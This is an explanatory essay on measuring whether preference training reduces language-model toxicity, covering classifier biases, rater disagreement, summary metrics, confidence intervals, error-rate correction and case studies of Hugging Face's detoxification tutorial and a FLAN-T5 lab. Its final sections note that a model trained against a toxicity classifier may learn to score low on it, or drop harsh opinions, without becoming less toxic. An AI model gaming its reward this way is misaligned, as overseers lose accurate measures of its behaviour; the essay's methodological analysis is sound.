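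According to Hartmann and colleagues, an early evaluation at Jigsaw by Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received toxic scores. The likely cause is that words for frequently attacked groups are more common in abusive comments than in others. A classifier can reduce its errors on the training data by treating these words as evidence of toxicity, but it will then make mistakes on polite sentences that contain them. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar pattern with "Muslim", which appeared in 3.9% of the original model's flagged completions and 11.7% of those flagged after strict filtering.

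*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity* tries to reduce this bias during training. Its classifier learns to predict both a comment's toxicity and which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations the comment mentions. About 405,000 of the Civil Comments have the labels for both tasks. In the paper's experiments, using this classifier as the reward lowered toxicity on prompts about such groups, though the only evidence is automatic scores.

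Dialect causes a similar problem. Sap and colleagues (2019) showed that classifiers tend to give higher toxicity scores to African-American English. Welbl and colleagues found the same when they used Perspective API to score a set of tweets. Tweets in African-American English scored 0.36 on average, compared with 0.26 for tweets in white-aligned English. The share scoring above 0.5 was 27.9% for the first group and 15.4% for the second. This doesn't prove bias by itself, because the two groups may differ in content as well as dialect.

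Welbl and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they used the tweets as prompts for their original model. According to Perspective API, 72% of the prompts in African-American English led to at least one toxic completion, compared with 59% of the others. But human raters saw almost no difference, with average ratings of 0.11 and 0.10. There were only 100 completions for each dialect, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

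Classifiers also make mistakes when hostile words have a friendly or critical purpose. Members of a group may reclaim a slur by using it about themselves, and people may quote a racist remark to object to it (a form of counterspeech). Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective API wrongly flagged both. This matters particularly for aligned models, because a model that has learned to object to abusive prompts may repeat some of the abuse when it objects.

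HateCheck, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, has 3,728 short texts. Of these, 69% are hateful, and the rest are non-hateful texts that are hard to tell apart from hateful ones. Vidgen and colleagues report that Perspective API classified 90% of the hateful texts correctly but only 48% of the non-hateful ones. Another classifier, LFTW R4 Target, classified 95% of the hateful texts and 93% of the non-hateful ones correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Perspective API, which may have correctly flagged some non-hateful texts for being rude. LFTW R4 Target also had an advantage, because the annotators who wrote its training data had guidance on many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. Since the texts are difficult on purpose, the 48% figure is a poor guide to Perspective API's accuracy on ordinary text.

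Classifiers make the opposite error with implicit hate, which they tend to miss. Annotators who tried to fool the successive classifiers built by Vidgen and colleagues succeeded with 18% of threats but 46% of entries that expressed hostility to a group indirectly. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate, which often depends on background knowledge. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a benchmark of toxic language that earlier tools had failed to detect, and found that Perspective API had serious shortcomings in several of the benchmark's categories.

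Scores also differ between languages. In an example Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective API gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Jain and colleagues note that it uses separate, simpler models for German and Portuguese, which may be part of the reason. Outsiders can't establish the cause of any of these differences, because Jigsaw hasn't documented who its annotators were.

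### What counts as the right answer?

All these error rates treat human labels as correct, but people often disagree about toxicity. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. For the original model's completions, Welbl and colleagues got 0.49. (The rank correlation between Perspective API and the ratings was also 0.49, but that is a coincidence.)

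Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the kind of text. Vidgen and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.82 in their second round, when annotators invented hateful entries. Alpha fell to 0.55 in the third round and 0.52 in the fourth, when annotators based their entries on real hateful content and included more implicit abuse. High agreement on a dataset can therefore mean that its examples are easy to label.

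Welbl and colleagues list cases that their raters found ambiguous, including neutral reports about war and crime, quotations of toxic remarks, sarcasm, discriminatory political opinions, rudeness towards Nazis and sexually explicit text. Clearer instructions would settle some of these cases, for example by stating that an article about sexual health is never toxic.

Instructions won't remove every disagreement, because people also differ about what is acceptable. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that annotators' identities and beliefs affect how they label borderline cases. Vidgen and colleagues noticed a related effect in their second round, which had only ten annotators. Their classifier did well on test entries from annotators whose other entries were in its training data, and substantially worse on entries from annotators who weren't in that data. Some of that drop may reflect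 writing style, since the annotators also wrote the entries.

Researchers' "ground truth" is therefore a summary of how particular raters judged texts under particular instructions. It often doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. Under majority voting, a text that six of ten raters call toxic gets the same label as one that all ten call toxic.

Researchers can keep that information by labeling each comment with the share of raters who called it toxic. Welbl and colleagues trained a classifier on the Civil Comments dataset this way. On the original model's completions, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings, compared with 0.49 for Perspective API. The two classifiers differ in other ways too, so the labels may not be the reason for the higher correlation. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that any successor to Perspective API produce scores that reflect how much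 people agree.

Researchers also ask whether the labels capture the right concept, which they call construct validity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that tests of Perspective API on toxicity datasets usually use labels from the same annotation scheme as Jigsaw's training data. A good result then shows that the classifier has learned the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity. Tests on other datasets may measure a different concept. In one study they cite, Perspective API's best F1 score for detecting political incivility in tweets from members of Congress was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are correct with the share of target texts found, and 1 is perfect. This result is a good reason not to use the service to measure political incivility, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the service detects personal insults.

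The best evidence would come from people who resemble the model's users and judge its completions by the definition of toxicity used in the researcher's claim. This work is expensive and can be unpleasant. In a survey by Welbl and colleagues, about 62% of annotators said that the task affected their well-being more negatively than similar tasks without toxic text. Having people rate a carefully chosen sample is therefore more realistic than replacing the classifier altogether.

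### Can a flawed classifier still rank two models?

Researchers often defend automatic scores by arguing that a comparison doesn't require every score to be right. If a classifier exaggerates the toxicity of both models equally, the less toxic model will still score lower. Welbl and colleagues' results support this argument, since the average human ratings and average classifier scores put their models in largely the same order.

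The argument holds only if the classifier makes the same kinds of errors, at the same rates, on both models. The invented example below shows what happens when it does and when it doesn't. Before training, 10% of the completions are toxic. The classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Situation | Truly toxic | Toxic text caught | Harmless text flagged | Total flagged |
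|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| After training, same error rates | 4% | 80% | 5% | 8.0% |
| After training, insults are subtler | 10% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| After training, harmless text has fewer trigger words | 10% | 80% | 1% | 8.9% |

When the error rates stay the same, the classifier ranks the models correctly but understates the improvement, because the flagged share falls by 36% while true toxicity falls by 60%. If the insults become subtler, the flagged share falls by 40% even though the model is as toxic as before. A model could also appear to improve just because it stopped mentioning gay people. Researchers can correct for these errors if they know the error rates for each model, but a single published accuracy figure isn't enough.

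The condition is more plausible in a before-and-after test because both versions start from the same base model and receive the same prompts, so their completions have more in common than those of two unrelated models. But preference training can change how a model writes. The aligned version may swear less, write longer responses, or quote an insult to reject it, and each of these changes could affect the classifier's error rates. The errors could raise or lower the score.

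The experiments by Welbl and colleagues used methods other than preference training, but they show that a classifier's error rates can change considerably when a model becomes less toxic. It would therefore be unwise to assume that the error rates are the same before and after preference training. People should rate completions from both versions of the model without knowing which is which, and the sample should include completions with low scores, because any toxicity the classifier missed will be among them. This check matters most when the measured difference is small. Moderate changes in the error rates could easily produce a measured fall from 3% to 2%, but not one from 40% to 5%.

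## How are thousands of scores turned into one comparison?

A researcher who draws 25 completions from a model for each of 1,000 prompts, both before and after preference training, gets 50,000 toxicity scores. Whether the training appears to have worked depends on how they reduce these scores to one difference, and how much of that difference could come from chance or the scorer's mistakes.

### Four summaries of the same scores

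Let *n* be the number of prompts, *k* the number of completions per prompt, and *s*ᵢⱼ the score of completion *j* for prompt *i*. Average toxicity is the mean of all the scores:

$$\text{average toxicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

The share above a threshold has the same formula, except that each score first becomes 1 if it reaches the threshold (usually 0.5) and 0 if it doesn't. The other two common summaries keep only the worst completion for each prompt:

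$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j}s_{ij}\ge 0.5\right]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In the invented example from the first section, the untrained model's three completions about the late bus scored 0.02, 0.70 and 0.03. Suppose its three completions for a second prompt, about making soup, score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

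| Summary | Calculation | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | (0.25 + 0.02) / 2 | 0.135 | The score of a typical completion |
| Share above 0.5 | 1 of 6 completions | 17% | How often a single completion is toxic |
| Expected maximum toxicity | (0.70 + 0.03) / 2 | 0.365 | The score of the worst of *k* completions |
| Toxicity probability | 1 of 2 prompts | 50% | How often at least one of *k* completions is toxic |

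The share of responses above the threshold best matches the experience of a user who reads one response per request. The worst-case summaries suit a service where people regenerate responses many times, or where so many people send similar requests that rare responses are bound to appear. Average toxicity uses the most information, but it can fall just because harmless completions score 0.06 instead of 0.12, a difference no reader would notice.

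The summaries can rank models differently. Jain and colleagues mostly report average toxicity, saying that all their metrics showed similar trends. But in the languages with the least training text, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open multilingual model Aya 101 had almost the same average toxicity (0.216 and 0.212) and very different toxicity probabilities (27% and 39%). In the languages with the most training text, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher average than Aya 101 but a lower toxicity probability. This could be because its high scores were concentrated on fewer prompts or because more of its completions scored just under 0.5, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which.

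### The number of completions

Both worst-case summaries rise with *k*, even if the model doesn't change. If each completion independently has probability *p* of being toxic, the chance that at least one of *k* is toxic is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table uses *p* = 1%. Its last column covers a model that gives the same completion every time.

| Completions per prompt | Toxicity probability, independent completions | Toxicity probability, identical completions |
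|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |

Toxicity probability rises with the number of completions per prompt, so 10% from a study with ten completions per prompt is no better than 22% from a study with 25. Expected maximum toxicity rises in the same way. Gehman and colleagues generated 10,000 texts from each of five models without a prompt, then repeatedly drew random batches and recorded the highest score in each. GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44 for batches of 25 and 0.65 for batches of 100. For most of the models, the expected maximum passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

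A single table can mix different values of *k*. Gehman and colleagues compared several ways of detoxifying GPT-2, including further training on non-toxic text and the steering method PPLM. PPLM took 14 seconds per completion, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they drew ten completions per prompt (*k* = 10) for PPLM and 25 for everything else. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM looked better, with a toxicity probability of 17% against 23% for the further-trained model. With 25 completions, PPLM's figure could have been anywhere from 17% (if the same prompts always produce toxic text and the rest never do) to 37% (if every prompt carries the same risk). The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method was better.

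Researchers who keep all their scores can make results with different *k* comparable by reducing the larger *k*. If 2 of a prompt's 25 completions are toxic, a random ten of them will include at least one toxic completion 65% of the time. Averaging this probability over all prompts gives the toxicity probability for *k* = 10 without generating new completions. This is a good reason to publish the individual scores. The share of completions above a threshold and the average toxicity don't need this adjustment, because extra completions make them more precise without systematically raising or lowering them.

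### When training makes the completions more alike

The last column of the table matters because preference training tends to narrow a model's range of outputs. For example, a model might give 25 varied completions per prompt before training, with 1% of them toxic, and 25 identical completions per prompt after training, toxic for 1% of prompts. Its toxicity probability would fall from 22% to 1%, but a user who asks once would be just as likely as before to get a toxic response.

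Expected maximum toxicity also falls. If toxic completions score 0.9 and the others 0.05, it drops from 0.24 to 0.06, while average toxicity stays at 0.06. The lower worst-case figures do mean that someone who regenerates a response 25 times is less likely to see abuse, but they aren't evidence that the model produces less of it.

Real training doesn't go nearly that far, but Li and colleagues measured a change in this direction. They calculated the perplexity of each model's own completions on toxic prompts. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is. A value of 6 means that each token was, on average, about as hard for the model to predict as a choice between six equally likely tokens.

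| Model | Base | After SFT | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Llama 7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |

Perplexity fell in all four models, by between 5% and 13% overall. In Pythia 1.4B nearly all of the fall came from SFT, while in Llama 7B more than half of the fall to 5.72 came from PPO. A 10% fall compounds over the tokens of a completion. For Llama 7B after PPO, a typical 50-token completion is more than 200 times as probable as before, although any exact wording remains extremely unlikely.

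These figures are only indirect evidence about the confound. Perplexity can fall because a model writes simpler sentences, even if its completions for each prompt are as varied as before. Comparing the completions for each prompt with one another would be a more direct test, for example by counting how many are distinct or how many phrases they share. Li and colleagues also used beam search, which favours probable text, so ordinary sampling might have given more variety at every stage.

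The confound could affect their own result because they reported expected maximum toxicity. If less varied outputs lowered that measure, average toxicity could have risen slightly even though they found a negligible net change. Reporting an average alongside any worst-case figure would show such a rise.

### How large must a difference be?

Suppose average toxicity falls from 0.06 to 0.05 on 1,000 prompts. To judge whether this could be chance, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set that the researcher could have used. The standard error estimates how far the result would typically move with a different sample. For one model, it is the standard deviation of the per-prompt averages divided by √*n*. For the difference between models A and B, it is

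$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts. If the models answered different prompts, *r* is zero.

With standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.12, the two standard errors are 0.0047 and 0.0038. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 0.0061 for the difference. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from a rise of 0.002 to a fall of 0.022, so there may have been no improvement. If *r* is 0.5, the standard error shrinks to 0.0043 and the interval runs from a fall of 0.001 to a fall of 0.019, so the same data support the claim that toxicity fell.

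When both models receive the same prompts, pairing their scores by prompt takes no extra work. Pairing should help in before-and-after tests because toxic prompts tend to raise both versions' scores. Jain and colleagues found that the correlation between a prompt's toxicity and its completion's toxicity was 0.65 in base models and 0.49 in preference-tuned ones.

#### Resampling prompts

A common mistake is to treat all 25,000 completions from one model as independent. Completions of the same prompt resemble each other, so 25 of them carry less information than 25 completions of different prompts. If differences between prompts account for a quarter of the variation in scores, treating the completions as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + 24 × 0.25), or about 2.6.

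Miller found errors of this size in real evaluations with related questions. The correct standard error was about three times the naive one on a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.9 times on a mathematics test that repeated the same questions in different languages. Translated toxicity prompts are related in the same way, so a researcher who pools the 28 languages of RTP-LX should treat all translations of one prompt as a single group.

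The bootstrap is another way to get a confidence interval. The researcher draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps every completion from both models for each prompt drawn. They recalculate the difference, repeat the whole process thousands of times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

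Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, which include expected maximum toxicity because it averages a single number from each prompt. The bootstrap is more useful for a percentage reduction, where the baseline in the denominator is also uncertain.

Error bars should come with a description of what varied. Li and colleagues' error bars are standard deviations from five runs, which show how much the results change when the models generate new text. If all five runs used the same prompts, the error bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which may be larger than the uncertainty they show.

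A model's score can change a lot when it generates new text. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Evaluating the model twice before preference training is a simple check. If those two scores differ by 0.01, a fall of 0.01 after training isn't convincing evidence that the training reduced toxicity.

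Comparing more than two models increases the chance of a false positive. Base, SFT, PPO and DPO versions of a model allow six pairwise comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 26%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that ranking several models requires both pairing their scores by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

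#### Skewed scores and sample size

Usually, most toxicity scores are close to zero and a few are close to one, so a handful of completions can largely determine the average. The median doesn't help compare models, because it is near zero for almost all of them. Reporting the share of scores above a threshold alongside the average is more informative, as is checking whether the difference between models remains without the few most extreme prompts.

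The usual standard error formula fails when a model produces no toxic completions, because it gives zero, which would imply that the true rate is known exactly. If 1,000 independent completions include no toxic ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would produce no toxic completions in about 5% of such samples.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ with a 5% false positive rate, it is

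$$n \approx \frac{7.85\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/k + \sigma_B^2/k\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the true difference between the models, and σ² is the average variance between completions of the same prompt. If every prompt carries the same risk, detecting a fall in the toxic share from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 prompts with one completion each, or about 230 prompts with ten completions each. But if a few prompts cause most of the toxicity, ω² is large, and adding completions does little to reduce the number of prompts needed.

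### Temperature and length

Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model draws tokens according to its own probabilities. At lower temperatures it picks the most probable tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, and Jain and colleagues used 0.7. Gehman and colleagues used another method, nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together account for 90% of the probability.

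Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness between completions, because this changes the behaviour being tested. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a particular insult 30% of the time and a particular polite reply 70% of the time. If it always chose the more probable reply, the toxic share for that prompt would fall from 30% to zero. If the proportions were reversed, the share would rise from 70% to 100%. Real completions don't follow this pattern exactly, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Drawing 25 completions at temperature zero would also be pointless, as they would all be the same.

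Using the same temperature for both models doesn't guarantee equally varied outputs, because the aligned model's probabilities are often already more concentrated. It is probably best to test the setting people will actually use and at least one other, to see whether the conclusion holds. Jain and colleagues tested only one configuration and acknowledge that others might give different toxicity levels.

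Response length has a similar effect to *k*. If every sentence independently has a 0.5% chance of being toxic, a four-sentence response has about a 2% chance of containing a toxic sentence, and a 20-sentence response has about a 9.5% chance. A model that learned to write longer answers could therefore become more toxic per response without becoming more toxic per sentence. Both measures are meaningful, and the per-response one matters because people read whole responses. Reporting average length and scoring pieces of equal length would help separate the effect of length from a change in toxicity per sentence.

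### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

None of these standard errors accounts for systematic mistakes by the scorer, so adding prompts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. But researchers can correct the share of scores above a threshold if they know the scorer's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

Let θ be the share of completions that are truly toxic. The scorer flags a fraction TPR of those, and a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − θ. The observed rate *q* is the sum:

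$$q = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\theta + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta)$$

Rearranging gives the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Most recent work on it concerns large language models that grade other models' answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a toxicity classifier.

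The table uses the invented example from the previous section, but with 1,000 completions per model and a larger drop in toxicity. The TPR is 80% throughout.

| Situation | Truly toxic | FPR | Toxic completions flagged | Harmless completions flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 12.5% |
| After training, same FPR | 20 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 6.5% |
| After training, higher FPR | 20 | 10% | 16 | 98 | 11.4% |

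True toxicity falls by 80%, but the observed rate falls by only 48% if the error rates stay the same. If the false positive rate on the aligned model's outputs is 10%, the observed rate barely falls. If it is a little above 11%, the aligned model would look more toxic than the original.

The formula recovers the correct 2% in both cases, but only with the right FPR. Using the original model's 5% FPR in the last row would give 8.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of error rates for several models means assuming the scorer behaves identically on all of them. Since preference training can change the error rates, each version of the model needs its own human-labelled sample.

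The correction can also be very imprecise. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies errors when the two rates are close and is undefined when they are equal. When toxicity is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR. Suppose people judge 200 completions harmless, and the scorer flagged ten of them. The estimated FPR is 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The corrected rate of 2% for the aligned model in the second row then has a standard error of 2 points from this source alone, so its confidence interval includes zero and extends to nearly 6%.

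Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 3,100 labelled harmless completions. People could get the same precision by labelling about 750 randomly sampled completions from the aligned model and counting the toxic ones. With a scorer this inaccurate and toxicity this rare, using the human labels directly would be better.

A low TPR, by contrast, means that the scorer misses much of the toxic text. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle transactions, found that its automatic judge caught only about a fifth of certain failures. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate. If a toxicity scorer with a TPR of 20% never flagged harmless text, an observed rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 5%.

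Researchers can extend the bootstrap to include all of this uncertainty in the final figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole scientific papers 10,000 times to estimate how often pairs of review comments were similar. Each time, it also drew new error rates for the automatic judge from the range that the human-labelled data supported, then reapplied the correction. A toxicity study could do the same with prompts.

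The formula doesn't apply directly to average toxicity or the worst-case summaries. False positives especially inflate toxicity probability, because each completion is another chance for one. If the FPR is 5% and mistakes are independent, a model that never produced anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 72% with 25 completions per prompt. Even an FPR of 1% would give 22%.

### A test based on a small human-labelled sample

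Sometimes the aim is to show that a model's true failure rate is below some limit, rather than to estimate the rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for this that uses a large set of completions graded by an imperfect judge and a small set that people have also labelled. The test starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the limit and certifies the model only if the data make this implausible.

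First, the researcher estimates the judge's TPR and FPR from the human-labelled set. Next, they use the formula for the observed rate to translate the limit into the rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit. They then lower that figure by a safety margin, which covers chance variation in both datasets. If α is the limit and α′ its translated value, the cut-off for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model is

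$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

where *n*_J is the number of completions graded only by the judge, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers that people labelled as failures and as acceptable. A smaller human-labelled set gives a larger margin, so uncertainty about the judge makes certification harder.

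Suppose the aligned model has 2% toxicity, the scorer has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and the researcher wants to show that the toxic share is below 5%. They have 10,000 scored completions and another 510 that people have labelled, 10 toxic and 500 harmless. If the toxic share were exactly 5%, the scorer would be expected to flag 8.75% of completions. The safety margin lowers the cut-off to about 6.8%. The scorer flags 6.5%, so the model narrowly passes.

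But people found only 10 toxic completions in 510, or 2%. A standard test of those labels alone would have a cut-off of 3.4%, so the model would pass by a wider margin without the scorer. Feng and colleagues derived the exact condition under which the judge helps, and this scorer does not meet it. For a model with 2% toxicity and a limit of 5%, a scorer with a TPR of 95% would need an FPR of roughly 1% or less to help. The method is more useful when failures are common. The paper's simulations used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge.

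Feng and colleagues also tested the method on real data, including Alpaca 7B responses with human safety labels. The rate of wrongful certification stayed near the intended 5%, and with accurate judges the test recognised acceptable models more often than a test using human labels alone. In the experiments on toxic comments, however, a failure meant that a small model had misclassified a comment. Those experiments show that the method works on such text, but they don't show how well it would work on a language model's own toxic output.

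The guarantee's stated 5% risk is approximate. The error shrinks as the samples grow, but according to the paper, the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they usually are after successful training. In one of the paper's examples, the labelled set had only 25 texts and gave a misleading estimate of the judge's error rates, so the test certified a model with a 41% failure rate, although the limit was 30%. The guarantee also assumes that the human labels are correct.

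Prediction-powered inference, an alternative method, usually identified acceptable models more often in the same experiments. It starts with the toxicity rate from human labels on the small set, then adjusts it by the difference between the scorer's rates on the small and large sets. If people call 2% of the small set toxic, and the scorer flags 7% of that set but 6.5% of the large one, the small set probably contains a slightly higher share of toxic text than the large one. The basic version would lower the estimate to 1.5%. Later versions make a smaller adjustment when the scorer is unreliable. Feng and colleagues prefer to model the true and false positive rates explicitly because this shows what kind of mistakes the scorer makes.

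Their test compares one model with a fixed limit, so passing it doesn't show that training reduced toxicity. To measure that, a researcher could use human labels from the model before and after training to estimate a corrected rate for each version, then calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

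## What happens when the classifier used as the reward also grades the result?

Preference training can change how often a toxicity classifier makes mistakes. This is more likely when the classifier also supplied the reward, because reinforcement learning makes completions with low toxicity scores more probable, even when the scores are wrong. Grading the trained model with the same classifier then mainly measures how well the model has learned to get low scores from it.

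### Hugging Face's detoxification experiment

Hugging Face wrote its detoxification tutorial to demonstrate TRL, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. It first scored four small base models with LFTW R4 Target on a subset of RealToxicityPrompts. BLOOM 560M had a mean toxicity of 0.008, GPT-2 and OPT-350M each had 0.016, and GPT-Neo 125M had 0.020. Hugging Face chose GPT-Neo 125M as its smallest model to train because it had the highest score, and also trained the larger GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J 6B.

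PPO learns little about toxicity if every completion is polite. Hugging Face therefore kept only RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, and used 10 to 15 tokens of context. The LFTW R4 Target classifier scored the generated text, and its raw "neutral" logit was the reward. Hugging Face also froze some layers of the 6-billion-parameter model to fit it on one graphics card.

For the final test, each model generated 30 tokens after each of 400 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic. Hugging Face published the means and standard deviations of the scores. The intervals below treat the scores before and after training as independent samples.

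| Model | Mean before (SD) | Mean after (SD) | Fall | Relative fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.1627 (0.2997) | 0.1148 (0.2506) | 0.048 | 29% | 0.010 to 0.086 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.1884 (0.3178) | 0.0916 (0.2104) | 0.097 | 51% | 0.059 to 0.134 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.1699 (0.3033) | 0.1510 (0.2798) | 0.019 | 11% | −0.022 to 0.059 |

For GPT-J, dividing each standard deviation by √400 gives standard errors of 0.0152 and 0.0140, which combine to about 0.021 for the difference. The score fell by 0.019, which is less than that standard error, so the fall can't be distinguished from zero. Hugging Face calls the gap less clear for this model and suggests larger batches and fewer frozen layers. Those changes might help, but the result is also consistent with PPO having had no effect on GPT-J's score.

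If the models completed the same comments, pairing the scores would narrow the intervals. But GPT-J's interval would exclude zero only if the correlation between its scores before and after training were at least about 0.78, which seems unlikely with a single random completion per comment. With independent samples, a test would need about 3,700 comments per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size.

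The intervals leave out variation between training runs. Hugging Face also kept the three models it considered best, and it mentions that larger batches gave better results on the test set. If test scores influenced which models it kept, the published falls in toxicity are probably somewhat too large.

Before any training, GPT-Neo 125M averaged 0.020 in the first measurement and 0.163 in the last. Most of this gap probably comes from the prompts, because the final test used only toxic comments and a base model tends to continue in the tone of its prompt. If harmless completions score 0.01 and toxic ones 0.90, a mean of 0.020 corresponds to about 1% toxic completions and a mean of 0.163 to about 17%. A change of classifier between the two measurements could also have contributed.

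### Which classifier graded the final test?

Hugging Face scored the final completions with the toxicity measurement in its Evaluate library. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* lists LFTW R4 Target as the default classifier, which also supplied the reward in this experiment.

But Hugging Face may not have used the default classifier. *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (younesbelkada, 2023) is a script that loads a Danish classifier and closely matches the final test. It uses the same dataset, 400 samples and up to 30 new tokens, and it saves a mean and a standard deviation for each model. Its author appears to be the person whose account hosts the detoxified models.

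The Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection* describes a model that detects offensive Danish text. The model is a poor choice for English. In an example on the measurement card, LFTW R4 Target gives "he is a douchebag" a score of 0.8564, while the Danish classifier gives it 0.0203. The Danish classifier gives the harmless sentence "she went to the library" 0.0176, so it barely separates the two.

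The choice of the Danish model may have been an accident. The card uses that model to show how to load a different classifier, and the line in the script is nearly identical. In *The example script seems to not work*, ybelkada reported that the card's example crashed because the measurement's toxic label didn't match any of the model's labels. Hugging Face hosts a modified copy of the measurement in which the default label is "offensive", which is one of the Danish model's labels. The script uses this copy without specifying a label, so it would have crashed with LFTW R4 Target, whose labels are "nothate" and "hate".

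It is uncertain whether this script produced the published table. If it did, the final scorer was independent of the reward but designed for another language. If Hugging Face used the default classifier instead, the same classifier supplied both the reward and the grades. In either case, the drop in GPT-Neo 2.7B's toxicity score is much too large to be chance, but it is not good evidence of how much less toxic the model became.

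The script could also have left some of the toxic comments used as prompts in the text it scored. It removes each comment by searching the output for an exact copy, so the search would fail if converting the comment to tokens and back changed even a space. The comment would then count towards the score, raising both means and shrinking the difference between them.

### The same design in a teaching exercise

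In a widely taught lab exercise based on the same idea, students train FLAN-T5 Base, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, to write less toxic summaries of everyday conversations. Fernando (2023) published a complete run in *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries*. The same classifier, LFTW R4 Target, supplied the reward during training and graded the summaries before and after training.

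Training consisted of ten PPO steps with 16 conversations each and changed only about 1.4% of the model's parameters. The test used 11 conversations instead of the intended ten because the loop stops one conversation late. Mean toxicity rose from 0.0297 to 0.0434, which the code reports as an "improvement" of −45.99%. The difference of 0.0137 has a standard error of about 0.022 if the two sets of scores are independent, so the rise could easily be chance, as could a 46% improvement in another run.

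Two features of the design leave little for the test to detect. The conversations are mostly about topics such as flights and shopping, so there is hardly any toxicity to remove. The code also scores each summary together with its conversation, in both training and testing, so much of the scored text is the same whatever the model writes.

In the lab's demonstration, a sentence reporting that someone called a film "terrible, dumb and stupid" gets a toxicity score of 0.74. This is a false positive by the classifier's definition of hate, because the insult is aimed at a film, not a group of people. With enough training on this reward, PPO could teach the model to leave harsh opinions out of its summaries even when the speakers expressed them.

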